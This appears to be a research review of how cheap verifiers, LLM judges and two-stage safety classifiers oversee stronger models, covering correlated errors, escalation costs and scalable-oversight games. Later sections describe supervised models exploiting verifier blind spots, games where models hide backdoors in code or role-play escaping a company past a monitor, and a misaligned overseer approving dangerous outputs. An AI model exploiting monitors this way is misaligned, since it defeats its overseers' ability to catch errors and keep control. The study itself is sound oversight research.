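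Judges accepted fewer correct answers on harder problems, but the share of wrong answers they rejected showed no clear trend. This is probably because judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The chance that the bags end up with the same contents is 1/3. GPT-4o, as the judge, calculated 1/5 and rejected a correct solution. On hard problems, 39% of false rejections involved this kind of mistake in the judge's own working.

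The strength of the supervised model mainly affected how well judges caught wrong answers. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The team used only problems that every model had failed at least once, so the stronger model's errors did not simply come from harder problems. Weak models more often contradicted themselves, as Llama did with the primes, while strong models reasoned consistently from an early mistake. Qwen3-32B and the judge are both Qwen models, which may explain part of the drop, but nearly all the judges showed the same pattern.

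Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, used GPT-4o-mini as the judge throughout and changed only the size of the supervised model. On school mathematics, the judge accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5B parameters and 55% of those from the 14B version. OpenAI made the judge and Alibaba made the supervised models, so a shared developer can't explain the increase. But the larger model fails on fewer and harder problems, so the increase reflects the difficulty of those problems as well as subtler errors.

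A stronger judge caught most of the wrong answers that a weaker one missed. On harder competition problems, GPT-4o-mini accepted 42% of a 7B model's wrong answers, while GPT-4.1 accepted about 5%. GPT-4.1 was also too strict. It rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, so it must have rejected about one in seven correct answers.

### When a small overseer matches a large one

Zhou and colleagues also used judges as filters, removing the answers each judge rejected and measuring how much the share of correct answers rose. The gain with Qwen2.5-7B, the smaller judge, was close to the gain with GPT-4o on the easiest problems, on the hardest problems, and when the supervised model was strong.

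This is weak support for small overseers, because neither judge helped much in these situations. Filtering added at most about ten points. Most answers to easy problems were already correct, and neither judge could reliably tell right answers from wrong ones on hard problems. More capable judges did little better, and balanced accuracy in mathematics levelled off at about 65%. When the supervised model was strong, both judges missed too many of its errors. On problems of medium difficulty, however, balanced accuracy rose steadily with the judge's ability to solve problems (correlation above 0.9).

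A study that finds a cheap verifier matches an expensive one should therefore also report the result with no verifier. The level at which these judges stopped improving may also be out of date, since the strongest model in the main comparison was GPT-4o, and a current frontier model can solve many of the problems it could not.

The same results give developers a reason to pair a good overseer with a weaker supervised model. On moderately easy problems, filtering with GPT-4o cut the gap between Google's Gemma 2 9B and 27B models from 10.3 to 2.5 points, because the smaller model's errors were easier to catch.

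### Judging a relative

Lu and colleagues compared how models judged their own solutions, those of other models in their family, and those of models from other families. Models that were better at solving problems were more accurate judges overall. But they were more likely than weaker models to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family, and slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Verifier gain was smallest when a model judged itself and largest when it judged another family.

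Bias toward relatives may be only part of the explanation. Strong models tend to come from strong families, whose errors are harder for any judge to catch. Strong reasoning models also check their own work without being asked. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A model that misses an error during such a check is likely to miss it again when it verifies the finished solution.

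However, Lu and colleagues found that similarity also mattered between models from different families. Across 108 such pairings, judges accepted more wrong solutions from models whose written solutions resembled their own.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, separated similarity from accuracy more carefully. They built on a simple measure of how far two models' mistakes overlap:

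similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Here, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' own version counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

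In one study, nine judge models marked answers from 39 models without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own. With accuracy controlled for, the correlation between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and was generally higher for small judges. Choosing a judge from another company therefore doesn't remove the bias if the two models still make similar mistakes.

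Models' mistakes seem to overlap more as the models improve. Among 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same in larger collections. When two models were both wrong on a four-option question, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. Agreement was higher between models that shared a developer or base architecture, and also between more accurate models. The cause is unclear, but errors in the answer keys may contribute, because two accurate models would agree on a right answer that the key marks as wrong.

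### Ability and overlap together

The results so far point to two quantities: how often the overseer is wrong about the task, and how often its mistakes match the supervised model's. A simple case shows how they combine. Suppose an overseer answers each question itself and passes only answers that match its own. Then

false acceptance rate = A × B

where A is the share of the supervised model's errors on which the overseer is also wrong, and B is the share of these joint errors on which both give the same wrong answer.

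| Overseer also wrong (A) | Same wrong answer (B) | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 24% |
| 40% | 33% | 13% |
| 20% | 60% | 12% |
| 20% | 33% | 7% |

An overseer whose mistakes are unrelated to those of the system it checks can catch about as many errors as one that is wrong half as often but makes similar mistakes. Unrelated mistakes don't reduce false rejections, though, because the overseer still rejects every correct answer to a question it gets wrong itself. Kim and colleagues found both effects when they marked models against a judge's own answers. Judges underrated models more accurate than themselves and overrated less accurate ones, especially related models.

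Which quantity matters more depends on the task, according to Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*. Their second model doesn't give a verdict. It reads the answer once, and the researchers measure how unlikely it finds each token:

surprise = exp(−average log probability of the answer's tokens)

If a second model assigns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 to the two tokens of an answer, its surprise is 2. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.02, its surprise is 10, which suggests an error. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, surprise had an average ranking score of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's own uncertainty. A checker the same size as the answering model but from another family did as well as a much stronger checker. For example, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.90 when it checked OLMo-7B and 0.84 when it checked Qwen2.5-0.5B.

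On TriviaQA, where models have to recall facts without a list of options, a stronger second model helped. Pairs with a large gap in accuracy averaged 0.78, and pairs with a small gap averaged 0.59. A second model of similar strength often lacks the same facts, so its surprise is a weak sign of whether the answer is right.

The MMLU result doesn't show that a weak overseer is enough, because in every pair the checking model was at least as accurate as the one it checked. Models of the same size can still differ in ability. Qwen2.5-7B answered 72% of the MMLU questions correctly, compared with 56% for OLMo-7B. The method also doesn't let the checking model reason. On school mathematics, surprise scored only 0.62, while having the checking model solve the problem and compare answers scored 0.90.

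Newer judges show that a weak overseer can seem a better second opinion than it is when its errors correlate only weakly with a stronger judge's. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the correlation between judges' errors was 0.42 for frontier judges from different companies, but only 0.07 between frontier judges and small open models. The small judges were wrong on about 34% of pairs, compared with about 11% for the frontier judges. These averages and correlations imply roughly the following for 100 verdicts by a frontier judge, of which 11 are wrong.

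| Second judge | Wrong verdicts it disputes | Correct verdicts it disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier judge from another company | 6 of 11 | 6 of 89 |
| Small open model | 6 of 11 | 29 of 89 |

The small judge catches as many errors as the frontier judge but raises about five times as many false alarms. Its independence makes up for its weakness when it checks wrong verdicts, but not when it checks correct ones. Small judges also gave limited help in voting. Adding five of them to six frontier judges raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, but GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% by themselves.

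A different design doesn't guarantee different mistakes either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three general judges with two similar decision models, JEV and Perplexity's Decider. Among the errors each decision model made with the most confidence, the general judges repeated 96% of JEV's and 87% of the Decider's, when independent judges would have repeated about half. Some of these may not be real errors. Most of the judges were stricter on average than the human raters, who may have followed conventions that the instructions left out.

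### Verifiers distilled from the family they check

When a small verifier checks the large model it was distilled from, or a closely related model, it may have low ability and also make many of the same mistakes. This risk depends on how many of the large model's mistakes the verifier learns.

*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) provides the cleanest comparison, using models from particle physics. It trained small models to classify jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. Each model was trained both on its own and by distillation from a larger teacher. In all 30 combinations of teacher and student, the distilled version repeated more of the teacher's mistakes. When two teachers disagreed, a student was more likely to make its own teacher's mistake. Distilled students also made far fewer mistakes on the background jets that their teachers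 classified correctly, so distillation increased both their ability and the overlap between their mistakes and their teachers'.

Language models can also inherit mistakes, depending on how they are trained. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained large models to end a list one item early about 20% of the time. The small models almost never made this error until they were trained on the large models' written lists, after which they made it at about the same rate.

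A newer method has the student write its own outputs while the teacher grades every token. The team tested two versions of it, which differ in how strongly training pushes the student towards a choice that it rarely makes. If the student makes the error with probability p and the teacher with probability q, the push for each decision is proportional to

forward version: 2 × (q − p)

reverse version: 2 × p × (1 − p) × (log-odds of q − log-odds of p)

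With q = 0.2 and p = 0.0007, the push is 0.4 in the forward version and 0.008 in the reverse version. As this predicts, after 42 training steps students made the error 13 to 23 percentage points more often in the forward version and less than 0.05 percentage points more often in the reverse version.

The reverse version still protects poorly when a verifier is built from its teacher's own family. Some students learned the error when they were trained for longer. Qwen3 students that already made the error in as few as 0.11% of their outputs reached at least half the teacher's rate within the 42 steps. A small model from the teacher's family probably already makes many of the teacher's errors at low rates. But Li and colleagues studied lists and database queries, so the size of the effect on verdicts is unknown.

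Overlap also arises when the judge's outputs help train the supervised model. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measures how much judges favour such models. The bias averaged 23.6% when the judge itself had written the training data, 8.9% when another model from the same series had, and 2.8% when a model from a different series had. Developers therefore need to know which model wrote the training data as well as which company made each model.

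These results seem to conflict with Malik and colleagues' finding that reward models gave better training results when they shared the supervised model's lineage, but both can be true. A related reward model may give useful rewards on most responses and still miss mistakes typical of its model family. Malik and colleagues measured average performance after training, not the errors the reward model missed.

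None of these studies tested the most important question here, which is whether the source of a verifier's training verdicts affects which errors it misses. A direct test would train two copies of one small verifier, each on verdicts from a different model family, then have both copies check errors from both families. If overlap matters as much as the evidence suggests, each copy would miss more errors from the family whose verdicts it was trained on.

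Until somebody runs that test, developers can measure the problem in their own systems. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) points out that a verifier can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the ones that the model it supervises tends to make. Developers therefore have to measure the false acceptance rate on the supervised model's own mistakes, not on synthetic errors or other models' mistakes. RewardBench 2 combines responses from 20 models, so a verifier with a high score may still routinely miss the mistakes of any one of them.

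## Can a cheap verifier do most of the work and call a stronger judge when unsure?

A cheap verifier can handle most cases and call a stronger judge when unsure, if its uncertainty identifies the doubtful cases and the stronger judge is much better at them. AI companies already screen their traffic this way at low cost. This helps little when the two overseers are almost equally accurate, and it doesn't correct the cheap verifier's confident mistakes, because the stronger judge never sees them.

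### Sending uncertain pairs to a larger judge

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) pairs an 8B reward model with DeepSeek-R1, a much larger general judge that reasons at length. The reward model reads a prompt and two responses and returns a score difference, which is positive if the first response is better, along with a measure of its uncertainty. The system uses that score difference unless the uncertainty is above a threshold, in which case DeepSeek-R1 reads the pair and picks a winner or declares a tie. The system then converts a win into a large score difference and a tie into zero.

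A reward model can be unsure because the two responses it is comparing are about equally good. People disagree about such pairs too, so a stronger judge adds little. It can also be unsure because the pair is unlike its training data, and then a judge with broader knowledge may help. Xu and colleagues wanted to send only unfamiliar pairs to the stronger judge, so they measured how far each pair was from the training data.

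Their reward model turns each pair into a list of numbers, φ. After training, the team ran the training data through the model once more and stored a summary of the φ values in a matrix, Σ. For a new pair, the model calculates

uncertainty: u = √(1 + λ × φᵀΣφ)

score difference = g / u

Here g is the raw score difference and λ sets how heavily unfamiliarity counts. The term φᵀΣφ is close to zero when the training data contained many similar pairs and grows as the pair becomes less familiar, so u is never below 1. Suppose g is 2 for two pairs. For the more familiar pair, u is 1.1 and the adjusted difference is 1.82, which the usual formula converts into an 86% probability that the first response is better. For the less familiar pair, u is 1.45 and the adjusted difference is 1.38, which gives 80%. If the threshold for u is 1.4, the system accepts the verdict on the more familiar pair and sends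 the other to DeepSeek-R1.

The team trained the reward model on only about 6,800 pairs and tested the system on RM-Bench. For comparison, they also sent DeepSeek-R1 the same number of pairs chosen at random.

| Share of pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| 2.0% | 68.7 | 68.5 |
| 10.7% | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| 26.7% | 76.6 | 73.5 |
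| 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| All | 88.1 | 88.1 |

Sending a random 26.7% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 closed 27% of the gap between the two overseers, as expected. Sending the most uncertain 26.7% closed 43% of it. The same two overseers were used in both cases, so the extra gain came from the choice of pairs. The overseers differ in size, training and thinking time, and the experiment doesn't show which of these made DeepSeek-R1 better.

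Comparing results at an equal number of calls slightly overstates the method's advantage, because DeepSeek-R1 takes longer on uncertain pairs. On the original RewardBench, sending the most uncertain 24% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 took 540 seconds and gave an accuracy of 90.6%. In the same time, the system could send 42.5% of pairs, chosen at random, and reach 89.1%. The advantage was therefore 1.5 points for equal time, compared with 2.4 for an equal number of calls.

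The reward model was also weak. Skywork's newer 8B reward model, trained on far more data, scored 92.8 on RM-Bench by itself, higher than DeepSeek-R1 scored here. A developer with that verifier would have little reason to call DeepSeek-R1 on this material.

Xu and colleagues then used the system to train Llama-3.1-8B on about 20,000 prompts. The supervised model wrote four responses to each prompt, and the reward for each response was its average score difference from the other three. The model's win rate on Arena-Hard was 24.5% before training and 28.1% after training with the reward model alone. The win rate reached 29.8% when the system sent the most uncertain 18% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1, and 28.5% when it sent a similar number of randomly chosen pairs.

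These gains are small, and some of the differences are probably due to chance. In two of the three runs with random routing, the model did worse on Arena-Hard than the one trained without DeepSeek-R1, even though DeepSeek-R1 is the more accurate judge. The team didn't train a model with DeepSeek-R1 judging every pair, so it is unclear how much of the possible benefit the routing captured.

### When averaging beat escalation

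Lail and Markham got a less favourable result when they tested escalation from GPT-5.4 mini to full-size GPT-5.4. They had mini rate each response eight times and measured its uncertainty by the spread of the ratings. The spread was only a weak predictor of wrong judgments, with a ranking score (AUC) of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance.

They tried three ways of using the spread in mini's ratings. One replaced mini's score with GPT-5.4's for any response whose ratings varied widely. Another blended the two models' scores, giving GPT-5.4 more weight as the spread grew. The third used the spread to decide how many times to call GPT-5.4. The table compares two of these methods with simple averaging on RewardBench 2. Costs are relative to one GPT-5.4 call per response.

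| Method | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one call | 71.7 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, average of eight calls | 79.2 | 1.2 |
| Spread decides the number of GPT-5.4 calls, two or fewer on average | 74.9 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.4, average of eight calls | 81.5 | 5.0 |
| Blend of both models' scores | 80.2 | 6.1 |

Averaging eight calls to mini cost less than the cheaper escalation method and scored four points higher. The difference is uncertain because the escalation score comes from only about 340 held-out examples and has a margin of error of 4.7 points. The escalation method also seems to have taken its final scores from GPT-5.4 alone, which would waste the eight mini ratings already paid for.

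Replacing individual scores with the stronger judge's had a different problem. Changing one or two of the four scores for a prompt rarely changed which response ranked first, so accuracy hardly improved until the system escalated nearly everything. Xu and colleagues avoided this by escalating whole comparisons.

### When escalation is worth paying for

The two studies are compatible because the accuracy gap between the weaker and stronger judge was much larger in one than in the other. On RM-Bench, DeepSeek-R1 was 20 points more accurate than the reward model, whereas GPT-5.4 was only 2.3 points more accurate than mini with eight calls each. Even a perfect choice of cases to escalate would have gained little if the larger judge was barely better on them. GPT-5.4 also tended to be inconsistent on the same responses as mini (the correlation between their spreads was 0.42), so escalation often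 sent a difficult response to a judge that was also inconsistent on it.

The measures of uncertainty differ too. The spread of mini's repeated ratings mostly reflects noise, which averaging removes without a larger model, and it misses the mistakes that mini makes consistently. A scalar reward model always gives the same text the same score, so repeating the call adds nothing, and the text's distance from familiar material is more informative. Measuring that distance adds almost nothing to the cost of scoring, whereas eight calls to mini cost more than one call to GPT-5.4.

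The studies also made different comparisons. Xu and colleagues showed that a fixed number of calls is better used on uncertain pairs than on random ones. Lail and Markham compared escalation with other ways to spend the same money, which is closer to the choice a developer faces. Nobody has yet compared routing from a strong reward model with averaging several calls to a cheap general judge.

### The cost of confident mistakes

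A worked example shows how the cost divides between the two models and which errors remain. Suppose a developer needs 100,000 verdicts and the small verifier costs a hundredth of a cent per verdict. The large judge costs one cent for a verdict with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, at the GPT-5.4 prices that Lail and Markham used ($2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens).

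Assume also that the small verifier is wrong on 15% of all cases and the judge on 5%. The small verifier is wrong on 43% of the 20,000 cases it is least certain about, 14% of the next 20,000 and 6% of the rest. The judge is also less accurate on the uncertain cases, and is wrong on 12% of the first group and 5% of the second.

| Arrangement | Cost | Small verifier's errors left | Judge's errors | All errors |
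|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small verifier alone | $10 | 15,000 | 0 | 15,000 |
| Random 20% sent to the judge | $210 | 12,000 | 1,000 | 13,000 |
| Least certain 20% sent | $210 | 6,400 | 2,400 | 8,800 |
| Least certain 40% sent | $410 | 3,600 | 3,400 | 7,000 |
| Judge alone | $1,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Sending the least certain 20% of cases to the stronger judge removes 6,200 errors for $200. The next $200 removes only 1,800. Of the 8,800 errors left after the first step, 6,400 are cases in which the small verifier was confident and wrong, and even a perfect judge would not correct them because they are not sent to it.

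The outcome depends heavily on how well the small verifier's uncertainty predicts its errors. In this example, the least certain 20% of cases contain 57% of its errors. With a signal as weak as the one Lail and Markham measured, those cases would contain roughly a third, and about 10,000 confident errors would remain. Improving the small verifier can also be a better use of money than routing. If training raised its accuracy from 85% to 92%, it would make 8,000 errors on its own for $10, plus the cost of labels and training.

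*WebOverlay* (2026) reports this problem with a smaller screening model placed in front of a model that detects pop-ups and other elements covering a web page. On 2,364 pages, a threshold that halved the larger model's work missed about a third of the true cases. Catching nearly all the true cases required forwarding almost every page. *WebOverlay* recommends running the larger model on everything and using the screen only when demand exceeds capacity.

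A verifier's confident mistakes matter more in training, where the supervised model can learn to exploit them. Sending outputs that are far from the verifier's training data to the judge offers some protection, since many of these exploits will look unfamiliar. It won't catch bad outputs that resemble that data. Xu and colleagues' training run was too short to test this properly.

### Combining many weak verifiers

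Developers can also combine cheap verifiers instead of calling a stronger judge. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) presents Weaver, a system that combines 33 open reward models and prompted judges with 7B to 72B parameters. The success rates of individual verifiers differed by up to 37.5 points, so a simple average gives the bad ones too much influence. Developers could use thousands of labelled answers to set each verifier's weight, but such labels are expensive.

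Weaver estimates each verifier's accuracy mainly from how often the verifiers agree. In a simple case, half of the responses are correct and each verifier is equally accurate on right and wrong ones. If verifiers i and j have accuracies aᵢ and aⱼ and make independent mistakes, then

agreement = aᵢ × aⱼ + (1 − aᵢ) × (1 − aⱼ)

Suppose verifiers A and B agree on 74% of responses, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. These three equations give accuracies of 90% for A, 80% for B and 60% for C, without a single label. (Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% also fit, so the calculation has to assume that the verifiers are mostly better than chance.)

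Each verifier's vote then gets a weight of log(a / (1 − a)), which is 2.20 for A, 1.39 for B and 0.41 for C. If A accepts a response that B and C reject, a majority vote would reject it, but the weighted total is 2.20 − 1.39 − 0.41, or about 0.4, which corresponds to a 60% probability that the response is correct.

The full system allows for the possibility that a verifier is better at recognising right answers than wrong ones. It converts all scores to yes-or-no votes, drops the least useful verifiers, and uses labels for about 1% of the questions (often only five to ten) to estimate how many responses are correct.

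The weak point is the assumption that verifiers make independent mistakes, since models' errors overlap even across developers. Suppose B and C in the example share a few mistakes and agree on 60% of responses instead of 56%. The same equations then give 81% for A, 89% for B and 63% for C, so B appears to be the best verifier even though A still is. Sharing mistakes can therefore give verifiers more influence.

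Weaver still did well in tests. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 responses to each question in four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Its first response was correct 68.4% of the time, and its most common answer 72.2%. The response Weaver chose was correct 87.7% of the time, slightly above the 86.7% for a single response from OpenAI's o3-mini. At least one of the 100 responses was correct for 91.9% of the questions, so no selection method could have scored higher than that.

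The team also averaged the ten reward models with the highest RewardBench scores, and got only 69.1%. That comparison overstates the value of the weights, because Weaver used more verifiers. When both methods used the same verifiers, Weaver scored 2.4 to 10.1 points higher, depending on the benchmark.

Running 33 models on every response takes a lot of compute, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues distilled Weaver into one model of about 400 million parameters. They trained it to predict, from a question and a response, Weaver's probability that the response is correct. It kept 98.2% of Weaver's performance. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it selected a correct answer about 71% of the time, compared with 72% for Weaver and 47% for choosing the most common answer.

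The paper reports that the small model uses up to 99.97% less verification compute than Weaver. The paper's figures for a set of 100 responses imply a saving of about 97%, since Weaver used 35.35 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of calculations) and the small model used 1.01. Either saving would make it practical to check every response.

Distilling Weaver into a small model reduces the compute needed to judge answers, but it gives the small model no new evidence about which answers are right, and it can pass on Weaver's mistakes. The small model also replaces 33 separate votes with one number, so a developer can no longer see which verifiers disagreed, or add a better verifier without repeating the distillation.

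The result also doesn't show that the small model is good at checking science in general. The team trained it on 80% of the data from a benchmark and tested it on the other 20%, so the test data closely resembled the training data. On a new subject, it might lose much more than 2% of Weaver's performance, and the developer would need the original verifiers or fresh labels to find out.

### Two-stage checking in products

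Companies that screen traffic for dangerous requests have an advantage over developers who grade answers, because nearly all of the traffic is harmless and much of it is obviously so. A first stage that uses little compute can therefore clear most exchanges. Many false alarms are acceptable at this stage, because a flag leads to another check rather than a refusal.

Anthropic's original system for blocking help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons ran trained classifiers on everything. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system added 23.7% to compute costs and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on harmless questions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company reduced both.

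They first built a system from two trained classifiers. The smaller one cost about a third as much to run as the larger one and passed on about 10% of exchanges. Compared with running the larger classifier on everything, the cost was therefore

1/3 + 0.10 = 0.43

The first stage accounted for 77% of the system's compute, so making the second stage more efficient would have saved little. The system used 5.4 times less compute than the single classifier it replaced, but a more efficient version of the larger classifier had already reduced compute threefold.

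The next version used a linear probe as its first stage. The probe reads activations that Claude already computes while writing its response, so it adds almost no compute. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, the probe sent 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system refused 0.05% of queries, so it allowed about 99% of the flagged exchanges through. Anthropic estimates the added compute at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4.0.

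The final score gives the probe a weight of 55% and the classifier 45%. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other, and that combining the probe and classifier worked better than using either alone. Human testers found 0.005 serious failures per thousand attempts with the two-stage design, which also uses less compute, compared with 0.019 for the older design. The two stages account for less of the fall in refusals, because in the paper's own comparison the older design refused 0.073% of real traffic, not 0.38%.

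Both of Anthropic's stages had specialised training, whereas Google DeepMind tested a specialised first stage with a general judge behind it. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained small probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The system allows a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper threshold, and has a prompted Gemini model decide the cases in between.

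The probe alone had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash as a prompted judge, but it cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The weighting counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either overseer alone, and one combination had a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. Sending more prompts to Flash beyond a certain point increased the error, so the probe was probably more accurate than Flash on the cases it was sure about. But the margins of error overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. Google has since deployed probes in Gemini that were informed by this work.

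These probes are much smaller than any verifier discussed so far, but they rely on a frontier model to read the text and represent it in its activations. Their success therefore doesn't show that a small independent model would screen as well. But a specialised verifier can add very little compute when its developer has access to the supervised model's activations. In a 2025 test by Anthropic, a monitor that added only one layer's worth of compute detected slightly more than a separate classifier that added about 25%.

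OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, describes a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier checks only whether a conversation concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning model judges whether the response is safe to show. The classifier caught 96% of biology conversations, and the other 4% never reach the reasoning model. Of the conversations the classifier flagged, 74% were about biology. On deliberately difficult examples, the reasoning model caught 84% of the dangerous content, and 65% of its flags were right. If the 96% and 84% rates applied to the same material and the errors were independent, the two stages together would catch about 80% of the dangerous content.

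OpenAI published no cost figures for this system. Its safeguards for later models also use activations. The preview card for GPT-5.6 describes new classifiers that read them during generation and can stop an unsafe answer.

Screening for misalignment seems harder to do with little compute. According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI monitors all of its Astra model's tool-using work for outside customers and acknowledges that this takes significant compute. One likely reason is that an agent can misbehave on any subject, so a topic filter can't rule out most conversations as it can when the danger is biological.

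## Can schemes in which weak overseers supervise strong systems rely on specialised verifiers?

Specialised verifiers can probably do some of the checking in such schemes, mainly where people have correct labels that don't come from the strong system. There is no good evidence that a scheme could depend on them entirely. Nearly all the experiments on weak overseers have used general judges, and the main exception, prover-verifier games, covers school mathematics with known answers.

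### What the schemes ask of an overseer

The overseer has to be accurate enough on the strong system's own outputs, which may contain subtler errors than any the overseer was tested on. The strong system must also be unable to exploit the overseer's mistakes, or training will end in overoptimisation. And people need to be able to trust the overseer, because an accurate one with aims of its own could deliberately approve the most dangerous outputs.

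Cost also matters, and *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, an online essay, argues that people underrate it. If an AI agent submits a change to a company's code, someone who read the surrounding code, the tests and a log of the agent's work could eventually tell whether the change was safe, but nobody has time to do that for thousands of changes. The budget for each change therefore determines how subtle a flaw the reviewers will notice. On this view, scalable oversight is mostly about getting better verdicts for the same money, which favours cheap verifiers. But the essay also suggests that if larger models learn more from each label, developers may do best with far fewer labels of much higher quality, and could then afford a slow, expensive judge.

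### Oversight as a game

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often weak overseers succeed by treating oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger model that tries to get past it. They had many models play both roles and rated each model separately in each role, using the Elo system from chess:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((strong model's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

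They then compared these game ratings with a rating of each model's general ability, taken from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. They expected the relationship to have two plateaus. A model below some level of general ability, g₁, can't play the game at all, as a toddler can't play chess, so small improvements make no difference. Above a higher level, g₂, the model already plays perfectly, as two experts do at noughts and crosses, so further improvements make no difference either. Between the two levels, the game rating rises in a straight line:

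game rating = lowest rating + α × (general rating − g₁)

Here α is the number of points gained in the game for each point of general ability. Results from a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern, and the team then tested four games that resemble oversight. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one hidden enemy by discussion. In Debate, a judge decides which of two models is defending the right answer. In Backdoor Code, a model hides harmful behaviour in a program, which the overseer inspects. In Wargames, a model role-plays an AI system trying to escape from a company while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model decides what happens.

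Engels and colleagues used the results to study nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Every step must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. The table shows their estimates for a final system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, with the best number of steps for each game.

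| Game | What improves as models get stronger | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judging, but not misleading the judge | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Both roles, detection faster than deception | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Both roles, hiding faster than detection | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Monitoring, but hardly escaping | 9.4% |

Debate's lead is misleading because a judge that guessed at random would succeed 50% of the time, while a random player in the other games would almost never win. The estimates also fall further as the gap grows. The Backdoor Code result is a little less worrying than it looks, since stronger models' backdoors were more likely to work, but the working ones were no harder to detect. All these models were prompted to play roles, so the percentages are better for comparing games than for predicting what a real system would do.

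### What would 200 points be worth?

In this framework, specialised training would give an overseer a higher game rating than its general ability predicts. The numbers below illustrate what that could achieve and are not results from Engels and colleagues.

An overseer rated 400 points below the strong model in the game itself wins 1 / (1 + 10) of the time, or about 9%. If specialised training adds 200 points, the gap narrows to 200 and its chance of winning rises to about 24%, which is a large improvement but means the overseer still loses most of the time.

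The same 200 points would help more in a nested scheme. Suppose the strong model is 500 points above the weak one in general ability and 300 points ahead of it in the game, and each point of general ability adds one point to either role. A single step of oversight succeeds 15% of the time. Adding a model halfway between them cuts the overseer's disadvantage to 50 points at each step, so each step succeeds 43% of the time and both succeed 18% of the time. If every overseer in the chain also gained 200 points from specialised training, each step would succeed 70% of the time and both would succeed 49% of the time. But developers would have to train a new specialist for each step, because each would check a different system.

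No one knows how many Elo points specialisation adds. Engels and colleagues' overseers were all prompted general models. Results on fixed examples can suggest a figure, but they don't measure play against an opponent. After Kong and colleagues trained a 35B model, it caught 77% of flawed proofs, up from 52%. If each flawed proof counted as one game, that gain would be worth about 200 points, but nobody wrote those proofs to get past that verifier. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned answer checker was more accurate than the original on fixed answers but easier to exploit in training, so specialisation may even have lowered its rating.

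### Debate

Developers can also make the overseer's task easier rather than improve the overseer. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two strong models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. In a common variant, one model answers and another criticises the answer. In the problem about two random primes, for example, a critic could have pointed out that both people might pick 2, and the judge would have needed to check only that 2 + 2 is even. Proponents hope that true answers are easier to defend than false ones when an equally able opponent is looking for mistakes.

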